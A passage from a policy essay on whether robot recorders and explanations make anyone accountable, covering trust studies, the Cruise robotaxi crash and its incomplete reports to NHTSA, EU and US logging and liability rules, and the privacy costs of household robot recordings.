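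Explanations may also work best on people who are least inclined to question them. Wachowiak and colleagues cite research in which explanations repaired trust more effectively among people who already liked robots. The researchers suggested that an explanation gives them a justification for their existing attitude.

In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a field study in Sydney, people trusted a robot because of abilities it did not have. The researchers built what looked like a delivery robot and had it stop at a puddle with leaves in it. Two lenses then flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them could read a message saying that the robot was unsure about the obstacle and asking for help. Afterwards, ten people reported more trust in the robot, six reported no real change and one reported less. Some were impressed that it recognised its own uncertainty,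 and five thought it was gathering information to improve itself. It was doing neither, because one researcher was steering it with a gamepad and another was choosing its replies. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the message added to people's trust.

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) reports a result that points the other way. In the study, 232 people, most of them young, watched videos of a simulated self-driving car that described its actions. Each person saw nine situations in three versions that differed only in the car's explanation. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, it gave the correct explanation in one version, said it was braking for a cyclist in another, and said it was merging right because of a cyclist in the third.

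| | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence in the driving fell even though the driving was the same. The drop seems sensible, because a car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist may have a fault in its perception, as the Tempe crash showed. Every version in the study included an explanation, so the study doesn't show that correct explanations increase trust.

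These findings are consistent if people lose trust when they can see that an explanation is wrong. Kaufman's viewers could see the road, but the owner of the cup can't see a distance reading of 28 centimetres, and passers-by in Sydney couldn't see the gamepad. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier research in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system. They also describe conflicting evidence on whether explanations reduce or increase excessive reliance. A robot could make its explanations easier to check by also showing the camera image it used.

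An explanation should help people follow the robot when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, and measuring trust alone doesn't show whether it does. Suppose a robot gives 100 medicine reminders, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and its user follows 70% of each kind. She makes the right decision 62 times (56 right reminders followed and 6 wrong ones ignored). If a fluent explanation persuades her to follow 90% of each kind, she makes the right decision 74 times, but she also follows 18 of the wrong reminders instead of 14. A good explanation would make her more likely to follow the right reminders and less likely to follow the wrong ones.

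Wang and colleagues describe people's willingness to follow the robot in their medicine study as overtrust. However, the video never showed which time was right, and a schedule may well be more reliable than someone's memory. Their best evidence of overtrust is that 16 of the 35 people who blamed the robot for the disagreement would still have followed it.

### Do people need recorders in order to trust robots?

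The public seems more willing to trust robots without the transparency of a recorder than Winfield and Jirotka claimed in 2017. Most viewers in the medicine study followed the robot even when it explained nothing. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, by Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), participants watched videos of a robot picking up objects and putting them down, and after each one bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. After a failure, watching successful runs restored the robot's perceived reliability without any apology or explanation.

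*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) likewise found no significant difference in trust between planning software that explained its plans and the same kind that did not. Whether the plans were correct affected trust more.

Explanations may matter more when a robot's behaviour looks like a failure but isn't one. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. A player in another part of the building couldn't see that the robot was busy with something more urgent. Players' trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot gave a reason, but recovered better over time when it did.

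None of these experiments tested a recorder, and none involved a real injury. After a serious accident, people might care a great deal whether anyone can find out what happened, but they may still want other things more. For *Who Owns the Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 22 people about robots that coach users on their wellbeing. The participants wondered how they could know such a robot was safe, and proposed quality control, built-in safety measures and testing on a wide range of people.

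The comparison with aviation supports a more modest version of the 2017 claim. Few passengers know what a flight recorder stores. They trust aircraft largely because aircraft seldom crash, and recorders have helped investigators make crashes rarer. A robot's recorder could build trust in robots in the same indirect way, but this would take years, and someone would have to use the data.

### People who never chose the robot

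Bystanders have to deal with robots without any instructions. *Walking with Robots* describes how people in public places clear space for robots and adapt to their movements. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) reports near-collisions on crowded streets and people stepping aside at the last moment, and notes that the delivery robots are continually given right of way.

The Sydney study shows how hard it is to get an explanation to these people. Based on the researchers' estimates of foot traffic, about 13,000 people passed the robot in 15.5 hours. Individuals or groups stopped to help it 29 times, and in 27 of those cases they read the message. The researchers had hidden the message behind the lenses to arouse curiosity, so a screen would probably have reached more people. They also added a waving flag and a beep, but people often misunderstood these signals. Two thought the flag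 was a greeting, and three took the beep as a warning not to bump into the robot. A hospital visitor might not understand the lights and sounds on nextVac's vacuum cleaner either.

Some passers-by in Sydney looked around for the person in charge. The researchers interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and walked on, and five said they had left it alone because it was someone else's property. On a real delivery, there may be nobody for passers-by to find. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* describes an operator who followed a robot from a distance and went into a shop to stay out of the customer's sight.

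IEEE 7001 does little to help bystanders get an explanation. As Winfield and colleagues describe the draft standard, a robot reaches level 1 for the public by making clear that it is a machine, and the higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. They mention no level at which a bystander can ask why the robot did something, or even find out whose it is.

A spoken "why" function would be of limited use to a pedestrian who has just fallen over a robot that is already driving away. She first needs to know whom to contact. Winfield and colleagues proposed a label with the manufacturer's contact details, which would help, but the company that runs a delivery robot may not have built it. The operator's phone number and an identification number in large print would be more useful. Given the identification number, the place and the approximate time, the operator could find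 the right part of the record, unless the robot had already overwritten it.

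## Do records make anyone answerable for what a robot did?

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and drove away. The impact threw the woman in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company that General Motors (GM) controlled. The taxi braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. It then moved off, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

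The taxi recorded all this on video, and the engineering consultancy Exponent later worked out why it had moved off. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists the errors Exponent found. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's position wrong. Cruise explained in a blog post that the taxi had classed the collision as a side impact rather than a frontal one, and so pulled forward when it should have made an emergency stop.

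An ethical black box could hardly have done better. The trouble came from what Cruise told the authorities.

### What Cruise told its regulators

The best official account is the *Consent Order*, a settlement between Cruise and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A standing order on crash reports required Cruise to report such a crash within one day and update the report on the tenth day.

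| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 October 2023 | The taxi hits the woman and drags her |
| 3 October | Cruise gives NHTSA a video of the whole accident, then files a report that omits the dragging |
| 11 October | Cruise files its ten-day report, which also omits the dragging |
| 3 November | Cruise files an update, its first report to describe the dragging |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA and Cruise settle, and Cruise agrees to pay $1.5 million |

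NHTSA already had the video when Cruise filed the first incomplete report. The agency penalised Cruise over the written account because the standing order requires a description of what happened before, during and *after* a crash. NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both reports.

Cruise and GM commissioned a 195-page report on the affair from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. According to the programmer Dan Luu's notes on the report, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash. They planned to disclose it by playing the video. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that regulators received only part of the 45-second recording, which the law firm attributed to "internet connectivity issues". This conflicts with the consent order, at least for NHTSA. The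 order is the better source because both sides agreed to its text, but other regulators may well have seen less than NHTSA did.

The plan would have been flawed even with a perfect connection, because a viewer who has just heard about a hit-and-run driver may watch the first collision closely and miss a slow movement several seconds later. Cruise knew what the recording showed and could have described it in one sentence.

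As a result, California suspended Cruise's licence, Cruise recalled its driving software, and NHTSA opened a defect investigation, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, also began inquiries. EVMagz's *NHTSA Fines General Motors' Cruise $1.5 Million for Crash Reporting Violations* reports that California's utilities regulator fined Cruise $112,500 for providing incomplete information. CarPro's *GM's Cruise Fined $2 Million For Falsifying Crash Records* (2024) puts the federal fines at $2 million in total, made up of NHTSA's $1.5 million and $500,000 that settled a criminal case over a false report.

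The settlement also required Cruise to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety measurements. Cruise soon had little to report, because GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise's review of its old reports may have had a more lasting benefit. It added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

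All these fines were for what Cruise had failed to tell the authorities, not for dragging the woman. The consent order also expressly gives third parties no rights, so she could not base a claim on it.

### Four conditions

The case shows that several things have to be in place before a record makes anyone answerable:

- *Existence.* Somebody has arranged for the robot to record the relevant data, and nobody has erased it.
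- *Access.* Someone outside the company can obtain the record.
- *Interpretation.* Someone can work out what it means, and has enough independence for others to believe the result.
- *Duty.* A person or organisation has to give an account, and faces consequences for refusing or giving a false one.

In the Cruise case, a record existed, but access was uneven. NHTSA had the video within a day, while the public waited almost four months for the law firm's report. By then, a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission had ordered the company to attach the report to a legal filing, as Cruise acknowledged in a notice to the commission. Cruise might have published it anyway.

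Interpreting the records depended largely on people whom Cruise and GM were paying. In a commentary on the report, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both companies. The report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about GM's and almost nothing about communication between the two. According to Luu's notes, the investigators also did not interview regulators or assess the general safety of the cars. The findings are unflattering to Cruise, which is some reason to believe them despite these limits. But they reveal very little about how much GM, the parent company, knew, and no recording from the taxi could have shown that.

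The duty to report came from NHTSA's standing order, which made the omission an offence, with a separate violation for each day it continued. If a humanoid in a private home had fallen on a guest and dragged her across the kitchen, the manufacturer could have had an equally good recording but no comparable order to report the accident. In the cup accident, too, the log could be complete even though the owner cannot compel anyone to read it.

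Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing another. A manufacturer that records ten times as much data doesn't help an injured person who can't obtain any of it. Laws differ considerably in which conditions they cover.

### What the EU's Machinery Regulation requires

The most specific duties for robots are in the EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 (originally 14 January; IBF Solutions lists the corrections). The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, includes two logging duties in Annex III, which sets out health and safety requirements for design.

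The first requires a machine's control system to log data about interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on sale. The log must remain available for five years after the upload. A related rule requires the machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to provide that information at any time in an easily accessible form. The machine must also collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration, legitimate or not. This would close one of the gaps in the German trials of cleaning robots, where nobody systematically recorded the software versions.

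The second duty applies to machines "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. They must be able to record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of software that performs a safety function, and the data must be kept for one year. This is closer to the ethical black box than any other provision discussed here, because it concerns decisions and is compulsory.

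The logging requirement covers only safety functions, which protect people, such as stopping an arm when someone comes near. If a laundry robot stops for a child, the data behind the stop belong in the log, but its choice to turn left towards the wardrobe probably doesn't, even if its elbow catches a cup. The term "self-evolving" also describes many learned controllers poorly. A manufacturer may train a neural network, freeze it and sell the robot, whose behaviour then stays the same until the next update. The wording leaves room to argue that such a network evolved before the sale and isn't evolving now. That would be a bad result, because it would exempt some of the robots that are hardest to explain.

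The rule also doesn't specify how detailed the data must be. For a hand-written safety program, a manufacturer could store the conditions that triggered a stop. For a neural network, it might store the camera image, the output and the model's version. These would be data on the decision-making process, but they wouldn't explain why the network made the decision.

Access to the logs is the weak point. Both logs exist "exclusively" to demonstrate that the machine conforms to the annex, after a reasoned request from a competent national authority. The annex doesn't give an injured guest the right to ask for them, or a hospital that wants to investigate its own near misses, although the hospital may be able to negotiate access when it buys the robots.

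The annex has one requirement to give reasons: where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". The annex doesn't require the machine to store this explanation, and bystanders have no right to it. Still, a machine with this feature will already generate sentences such as "stopping because a person is ahead", and adding them to the log would take almost no extra work.

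These rules may not cover some home robots, because the regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under separate EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner easily fits that description. A manufacturer could try to argue that a humanoid that folds laundry is also an appliance, like a washing machine, but the comparison is strained for a robot that walks around and lifts pans.

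### The AI Act after July 2026

The EU's AI Act has specific rules for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes certain systems for hiring, education and policing. It can also be high-risk because it is a product that already needs outside assessment under other EU laws, or a safety component of such a product. Robots usually belong to this second group.

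The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, the records must include the time of each use, the database searched, the data that led to a match, and who verified it. For other systems, the manufacturer decides which events are relevant. The article doesn't mention reasons.

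Article 19 of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires providers (the companies that supply the systems) to keep logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. But if a care home's robot stored its log only on its own memory card, the manufacturer could say that the log was never under its control, so it had no duty to keep it.

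The European Commission's *Article 86* creates a right to an explanation, but it would be of limited help to someone a robot has hurt. It applies when a deployer makes a decision about a person based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only systems on the list of high-risk uses, and some of those are excluded.

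Suppose a warehouse robot monitors how fast people work, and the employer dismisses someone because of its figures. The employee could probably demand an explanation of that decision under Article 86, and the employer may be able to give one even if nobody can explain any of the robot's movements. If the same robot drives over the employee's foot, they have no right to an explanation under Article 86, because the employer made no decision about them and the robot's steering isn't on the list.

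The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, changed when the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to products. The law also moved the Machinery Regulation to a different part of the Act's first annex, which removes the Act's logging duties for AI in machinery. In the version published on EUR-Lex, only a handful of the Act's articles still apply directly to such products, and Articles 12, 19 and 26 are not among them. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes this as a shift to rules for each sector.

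The duties are supposed to return through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add requirements to it that reflect several parts of the AI Act, including Article 12 on logging, Article 19 on keeping logs and Article 73 on reporting serious incidents. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028, which could be more than 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. Until then, the only logging rules for robots it covers are the regulation's own.

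Article 26 is missing from the list of provisions that the Commission has to carry over. The additions will concern a machine's design and its manufacturer, so nothing in the list would oblige a care home to keep its robot's log for six months. Article 86 is missing too, although this matters little for robots. If the Commission wants the logs kept, it could require manufacturers to build robots that save them automatically, which would be more reliable than giving the duty to busy staff.

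### Getting the record into court

An injured person needs a way to obtain a log that is otherwise meant for authorities. In the EU, the best route is probably the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defective product even if no one was careless. The directive covers injury and damage to private property and drops the old directive's €500 threshold, so even the owner of the cup could in principle make a claim.

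Suppose a home robot spills boiling water on a dinner guest. The guest sues the manufacturer, and the case might go like this:

1. The guest presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as medical records and the host's testimony.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
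3. The court may require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, if the effort is proportionate.
4. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

This covers access and duty. It also begins to address interpretation, because a court could ask for a replay or a chart instead of a file of joint angles, which would satisfy nobody.

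The directive also covers controllers that nobody can explain. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the guest need only show that a defect, or its connection with the injury, is likely, and the court then presumes it. The guest doesn't have to find the reason for the movement inside a network with billions of parameters, and the manufacturer bears the risk that nobody can find it. A manufacturer can therefore be held accountable for a movement nobody can explain, as it could under a law that made manufacturers pay for every broken cup.

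The directive leaves two gaps. Its presumption for undisclosed evidence applies only to evidence the manufacturer has, so if a robot recorded nothing, the manufacturer has nothing to disclose. Its presumption for products that break mandatory safety rules applies only if those rules protect against the kind of harm that occurred, and a manufacturer could argue that a rule requiring logs doesn't protect against burns. An expert group advising the European Commission proposed a better rule in 2019, under which a missing log would count against whoever should have kept it.

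The directive and the Machinery Regulation also leave unclear whether a court can demand a robot's decision log. The regulation requires the log "exclusively" for showing conformity to an authority, while the directive lets courts order the disclosure of relevant evidence and makes no exception for such logs. "Exclusively" could explain only why the manufacturer has to keep the log, in which case a court can still demand it, or it could bar anyone from using the log for anything else. The first reading seems better to me because the second would leave the court to decide without the best evidence, but no court can have settled the question yet.

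The directive gives an injured person three years to sue, counted from when they know of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the Machinery Regulation requires decision data to be kept for only one year. A guest who spends 18 months in treatment before seeing a lawyer may find that the manufacturer has lawfully deleted the data. An early letter asking the manufacturer to preserve the data would help, if the guest knows which company to write to.

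### Rules for vehicles

Regulators have gone further with cars. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's control, requires a data storage system for automated driving. This records when the lane-keeping system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision or a serious fault. Each entry has a date and time and, where appropriate, a reason from a fixed list, such as the driver unfastening the seat belt.

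An automated car's records are mainly meant to establish whether the person or the system was driving. The draft standard for the ethical black box has no entry for this, although a home robot with a remote operator needs one just as much. The reasons in the car's records are short codes for handovers, though, and don't explain why the car steered left.

NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report crashes but doesn't tell them what to record. In 2025 the agency extended the reporting deadline from one day to five. A separate US rule sets the format of data in a car's event data recorder, but only if the manufacturer chooses to fit one. The advantage of the reporting order is that it makes a company commit to a written account. If NHTSA had relied on the video alone, Cruise would not have had to answer for an omission in a written report.

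China's mandatory national standard for data recording in automated vehicles, GB 44497, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a recorder, whereas the US order requires a report. The standard covers road vehicles, so it doesn't apply to a humanoid robot in a shop or a home.

Few of these rules require reasons:

| Rule | What it requires | Who can ask | Events or reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, intervention log | Interventions and safety software versions, for five years | National authority | Events |
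| Machinery Regulation, decision log | Data on safety-related decisions, for one year | National authority | Data from which someone might infer reasons |
| Machinery Regulation, communication | What the machine will do and why | Operator, beforehand | Reasons |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Logs, for at least six months | Mainly authorities | Events |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role in a decision about a person | The person affected | Reasons for the deployer's decision |
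| Product Liability Directive | Disclosure of existing evidence | Claimant, through a court | Whatever the evidence contains |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Handovers, emergencies and faults | Whoever national law allows | Events, some with a reason code |
| NHTSA's standing order | A written account of the crash | NHTSA | Events |

Lawmakers have good reason to focus on events. An inspector can check whether a log contains the time of an emergency stop, but could not easily check whether a network's stated reason was the real one. A strict duty to log reasons might fill logs with text that is merely plausible. It would make more sense to require hand-written programs to log their true reasons and learned models to log enough data for a replay.

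### The nearest human

Even a complete record can lead people to blame the wrong party. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complicated automated system, the human operator may absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and its makers. This can happen by accident or by design.

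One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the startled crew stalled the aircraft. The flight recorders showed how the pilots had handled the controls, and many news reports focused on their mistakes. But the automation had left the crew in a confusing situation with very little warning, and years of flying with an autopilot had given them little practice at dealing with it.

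A record can produce a moral crumple zone because human actions are easier to interpret than a machine's. For example, a home robot's log might show a remote operator taking over at 12.0 seconds and a pan falling at 12.8. A reader could easily blame the operator even if the network had gripped the pan badly at 11.5 seconds, because the log would record that grip as motor commands that nobody can interpret by looking at them. If the operator also saw the kitchen with a delay of 0.4 seconds, the delay would have left them only half of the 0.8 seconds after the takeover, which is hardly enough time to recognise a slipping pan and correct the grip.

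The operator can face serious consequences. After the Tempe crash, in which the software never recognised a pedestrian, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors had found no basis for charging Uber. She bore some blame because she had been looking away from the road, but the company had designed a job in which one person had to watch a car that usually drove itself.

The same kind of record can also protect people from unfair blame. Without the software's log from Tempe, the video of the driver looking down would have been almost the only evidence. In the staged exoskeleton accident, the manager assumed that the wearer had made a wrong movement, and the log gave investigators a reason to examine the machine instead. To protect people reliably, a record has to include what the person could have known. For a remote operator, that means storing the images as they appeared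 on the operator's screen, the delay, any alarms, and how many other robots the operator was watching. If the recorder stores only "human in control", investigators can easily blame the operator without being able to tell whether the operator had a chance to prevent the accident.

Cruise's taxi had nobody behind the wheel. A Fox Business headline reported that the company fired nine executives during the safety probe. Two cases can't prove a pattern, but it seems harder to keep the blame on a junior employee when none was in the car. The driver who fled could still be blamed, and did cause the first impact. A video that ended at the taxi's first stop would have been genuine but misleading. It would have shown a human driver causing an accident that the taxi could not avoid, and left out the taxi's next 20 feet of travel, which made Cruise responsible too.

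### Learning from accidents or paying for them

The two purposes of the ethical black box, preventing accidents and establishing who was responsible, pull in different directions.

The argument for keeping blame out of investigations, as aviation does, is that people will tell investigators more. An engineer who expects to appear in court has reason to answer narrowly, and the company's lawyers will advise it. Investigators then miss information that isn't in any log, such as a warning that a manager ignored. Manufacturers that fear liability also have a reason to record less.

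Cruise's conduct offers some support for this view. NHTSA collects reports to improve safety, but it can also use them to open an investigation that ends in a recall. EVMagz cites reports that Cruise employees tried to persuade NHTSA not to investigate and did not mention the dragging. They seem to have been defending their company. Cruise might have disclosed the dragging on the first day if it had been promised no penalties for reporting it.

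However, the injured woman needs compensation, and lessons for the industry don't provide it. Liability also gives companies a financial reason to invest in safety. Without penalties, a company may ignore a duty to report. Cruise filled the gaps in its four older reports only after the authorities had begun to pursue it, so in this case enforcement gave regulators more information. Blame-free reporting works among airlines, which can lose their licences and whose regulators know them well, but a start-up selling its first humanoid robot is under much less pressure to report honestly.

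A recorder doesn't always hurt the company that fits it, and some simple arithmetic shows who gains. Take 100 accidents in which, without a log, courts would find against the manufacturer half the time. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Robot really at fault | Manufacturer pays without logs | Manufacturer pays with logs | Pays if a missing log counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful manufacturer | 30 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
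| Careless manufacturer | 70 | 50 | 70 | 100 |

The careful manufacturer saves money by recording, because its logs clear the robot in 20 cases that the manufacturer would otherwise lose. The careless one does better without logs. If the choice is left to manufacturers, those whose robots most need investigating will be the least likely to fit a recorder. The expert group proposed in 2019 that a missing log should count against the manufacturer. If courts always applied that rule, both manufacturers would choose to record. The table assumes that logs settle every case correctly, which they don't, especially with learned models. But the careless manufacturer would still have an incentive not to record even if logs settled only some cases correctly.

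Liability discourages companies from keeping records when recording is optional and there is no penalty for a missing log. Once the law requires a minimum record and penalises its absence, a company can no longer protect itself by storing less.

The law can't compel people to be candid in the way it can require logs. That is a reason to protect statements to safety investigators but not logs, and a company should not be able to protect an existing log by giving it to an investigator. Strict liability, as in the EU's directive, eases the conflict further, because a burned guest can win by showing that the robot was defective, without needing an engineer to admit carelessness.

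The EU has not clearly decided whether a robot's decision log is meant for safety authorities or for people the robot injures. The word "exclusively" in the Machinery Regulation implies that the log is for safety authorities, but under the Product Liability Directive a manufacturer's data can serve as evidence for an injured person. Lawmakers could resolve this by stating that a court may order disclosure of the log in an injury case. They could also require the manufacturer to preserve the log as soon as anyone reports an injury.

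## What does recording cost the people around the robot?

The recordings that best explain an accident at home also show the household. A camera image from just before the cup broke would show whether a cat was in the way, and also who was on the sofa and what they were wearing.

The litigator writing on Mondaq imagines a home robot that misreads a child's movement, stretches out its arm and cuts her face badly enough to need stitches. Her lawyers ask for the robot's data to prove the claim and discover that it had been filming her bedroom continuously. It had also measured her face without her parents' consent and sent maps of the home to the manufacturer for AI training. The family now has a privacy claim as well, based partly on the kind of data that supports the injury claim.

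Guests have even less say, because they never agreed to anything. The litigator says a homeowner's insurance might cover a visitor's injury but probably not the owner's liability for recording the visitor. On the street, a recorder affects far more people. Thousands of people walked past the research robot in Sydney, and a delivery robot that filmed continuously on the same pavement would have recorded a large share of them in case one of them had an accident.

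### A vacuum cleaner in two courts

*Your robotic vacuum is a witness* (Fradella, Grispos and Joun, September 2026) describes a case from Taiwan. A husband who suspected his wife of having an affair opened the app of the robot vacuum at their holiday flat to speak to her. He saw her with another man through the vacuum's camera and recorded them. He used the footage to sue them both and won, but a criminal court then convicted him for making the recording.

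The Taoyuan District Court (2024) issued the civil judgment. *掃地機器人抓姦，罰15萬貴嗎？* (魏, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that a second civil court also accepted the footage, and gives the criminal court's reasons.

| | Civil court | Criminal court |
|---|---|---|
| Question | May the husband use the footage as evidence? | Should the state punish him for making it? |
| The wife's knowledge | She knew about the robot and could have removed it or switched off the camera function | A voice prompt doesn't prove that she heard it, or that she agreed to anyone filming her naked |
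| The recording | A slight intrusion, by the robot's own camera with its limited view | A separate, deliberate act, because he pressed "record" after he had seen the man |
| Result | NT$500,000 (about US$16,000) from the wife and the other man | Five months in prison, convertible into a fine of NT$150,000 (about US$4,700) |

Fradella and colleagues describe the husband's sentence as jail plus a fine, but the fine was a substitute for prison. They call both rulings defensible, which seems right. According to TVBS新聞網's *用掃地機器人捉奸「直擊妻全裸偷食」 綠帽夫獲賠12萬反判刑5月*, the criminal judges accepted that affairs are hard to prove, but held that he should have used the means least intrusive to his wife's privacy. He could still appeal.

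So footage can be good evidence even if making it was a crime, and an accident recorder's usefulness in court doesn't show that anyone was entitled to run it. The criminal ruling also depended on someone having pressed a button to film. An automatic recorder has no such button, so the decision to film would lie with whoever sold the recorder or switched it on. The Taiwanese case doesn't settle whether filming this way would be lawful.

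A better record might have protected the wife. She said she told her husband in November 2023 to disconnect from the robot, but her messages showed that request only on 28 December. The images were undated. The court could infer that they were taken during the marriage, because the flat became hers after the wedding, but it found no proof that he had filmed after 28 December. A secure time stamp on the images would have shown whether he had.

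### Who else wants the data?

Police may seek evidence from household devices that people bought for other purposes. Philenews' *Όταν η σκούπα-ρομπότ γίνεται μάρτυρας* reports that police in Greece are examining a robot vacuum cleaner after a double killing in Aigio, to find out whether someone started it after the killings, by hand or by phone, to clean away traces. Fradella and colleagues describe an earlier case in Arkansas, where prosecutors charged James Bates with murder after a friend died in his hot tub, and sought the recordings from his Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker.

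Privacy International expects in *my fridge my witness* that such data will seldom decide a case alone and will more often support or contradict a witness. After an accident, a robot's log could also be used against its owner. If a parent had told the robot to hurry just before it cut the child, the log would help the manufacturer blame the parent. Owners therefore have their own reason to switch a recorder off.

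Some people want the data in order to do harm. Philenews also reports that a man in South Korea who tried to kill his former partner had spied on her for days through her robot vacuum's camera.

Companies have also accidentally let recordings leak. In 2022, MIT Technology Review revealed images from development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum, one of which showed a woman on a toilet. As Fradella and colleagues explain, iRobot had sent pictures from test households to a contractor, whose workers labelled objects in them to train object-recognition software, and some workers posted the pictures in private social media groups. In another case, a man trying to steer his own DJI Romo vacuum found that he could control about 7,000 of them worldwide. Engadget's *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of* explains that DJI's server checked that he was a customer but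 not which robot was his. DJI says it fixed the fault with two updates in February 2026.

These leaks came from ordinary products that had no accident recorder. A recorder that sent its images to the same kind of server would add to what could leak.

### What does data-protection law require?

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. That includes video of a child in her bedroom and may include a log of when somebody was in the kitchen. The duties fall on the *controller*, the person or company that decides why and how to process the data. If a home robot sends its recordings to the manufacturer, the manufacturer will usually be one. The rules that matter most for a recorder are these:

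- *Purpose.* The controller must specify what the data are for and may not reuse them for something incompatible. A manufacturer that collects bedroom images to investigate accidents can't simply train its next model on them.
- *Minimum data.* The controller may collect only what the purpose requires. If joint positions would answer the question, it has no grounds for keeping video.
- *Retention.* The controller may keep data that identify people only as long as the purpose requires. The regulation sets no number of days.
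- *Access.* People can ask for a copy of the data about them. The copy must not harm the rights of others, so a guest who asks for footage of her own injury might receive it with the host's children blurred.
- *Deletion.* People can demand that the controller erase data about them, for example once it no longer needs them.

The right of access to personal data is hard to exercise for footage recorded on the street. To find one passer-by in a delivery robot's footage, the operator might have to search it for her face, which would intrude on everyone else in it. The GDPR doesn't oblige a data controller to identify people merely to answer access requests, so she would normally have to supply the place and time.

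The regulation exempts purely personal or household activity, which will often cover parents who keep their robot's recordings to themselves. But in the *Ryneš* case of 2014, the EU's Court of Justice held that the household exemption in the GDPR's predecessor didn't apply to a camera that a Czech man had put up after attacks on his home, because it also filmed the public footpath. The camera recorded in a loop, and its footage helped the police identify two suspects. The court added that his interest in protecting his family could still count in his favour. An owner whose robot carries shopping home along the pavement is in a similar position.

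The GDPR resolves the clearest conflicts between a duty to keep evidence and a duty to delete personal data. People can't have data erased if the law requires the controller to keep it or if someone needs it for a legal claim. An injured person who needs data about herself for a claim can also require the controller to keep it after the controller has no more use for it. Once the parents have reported the cut, the manufacturer can't cite privacy as a reason to delete the recording.

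Until someone knows that an accident has happened, the manufacturer can't tell which video to keep. To be sure of having the right ten seconds, it would have to keep months of bedroom video, nearly all of which would never be needed. The EU's Machinery Regulation, discussed in the previous section, gives a manufacturer a legal reason to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, but this can hardly be read as permission to keep everything the camera saw. Even if the law allows a year of storage, that year may end before an injured person sues and still be too long for everyone else in the house.

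A litigator writing on Mondaq counts about 20 state privacy frameworks in the United States. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects biometric data such as face measurements, with damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. If a home robot there scanned every face it met, each guest would have to give written consent first.

#### China's draft rules

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots on 2 December 2026. Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) reports that the public could comment until 9 December and that the rules were not yet in force. According to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), manufacturers would have to obtain informed consent, encrypt stored biometric data, build in automatic safeguards for private settings and delete data within set time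 limits. All data on a scrapped robot would have to be irreversibly erased.

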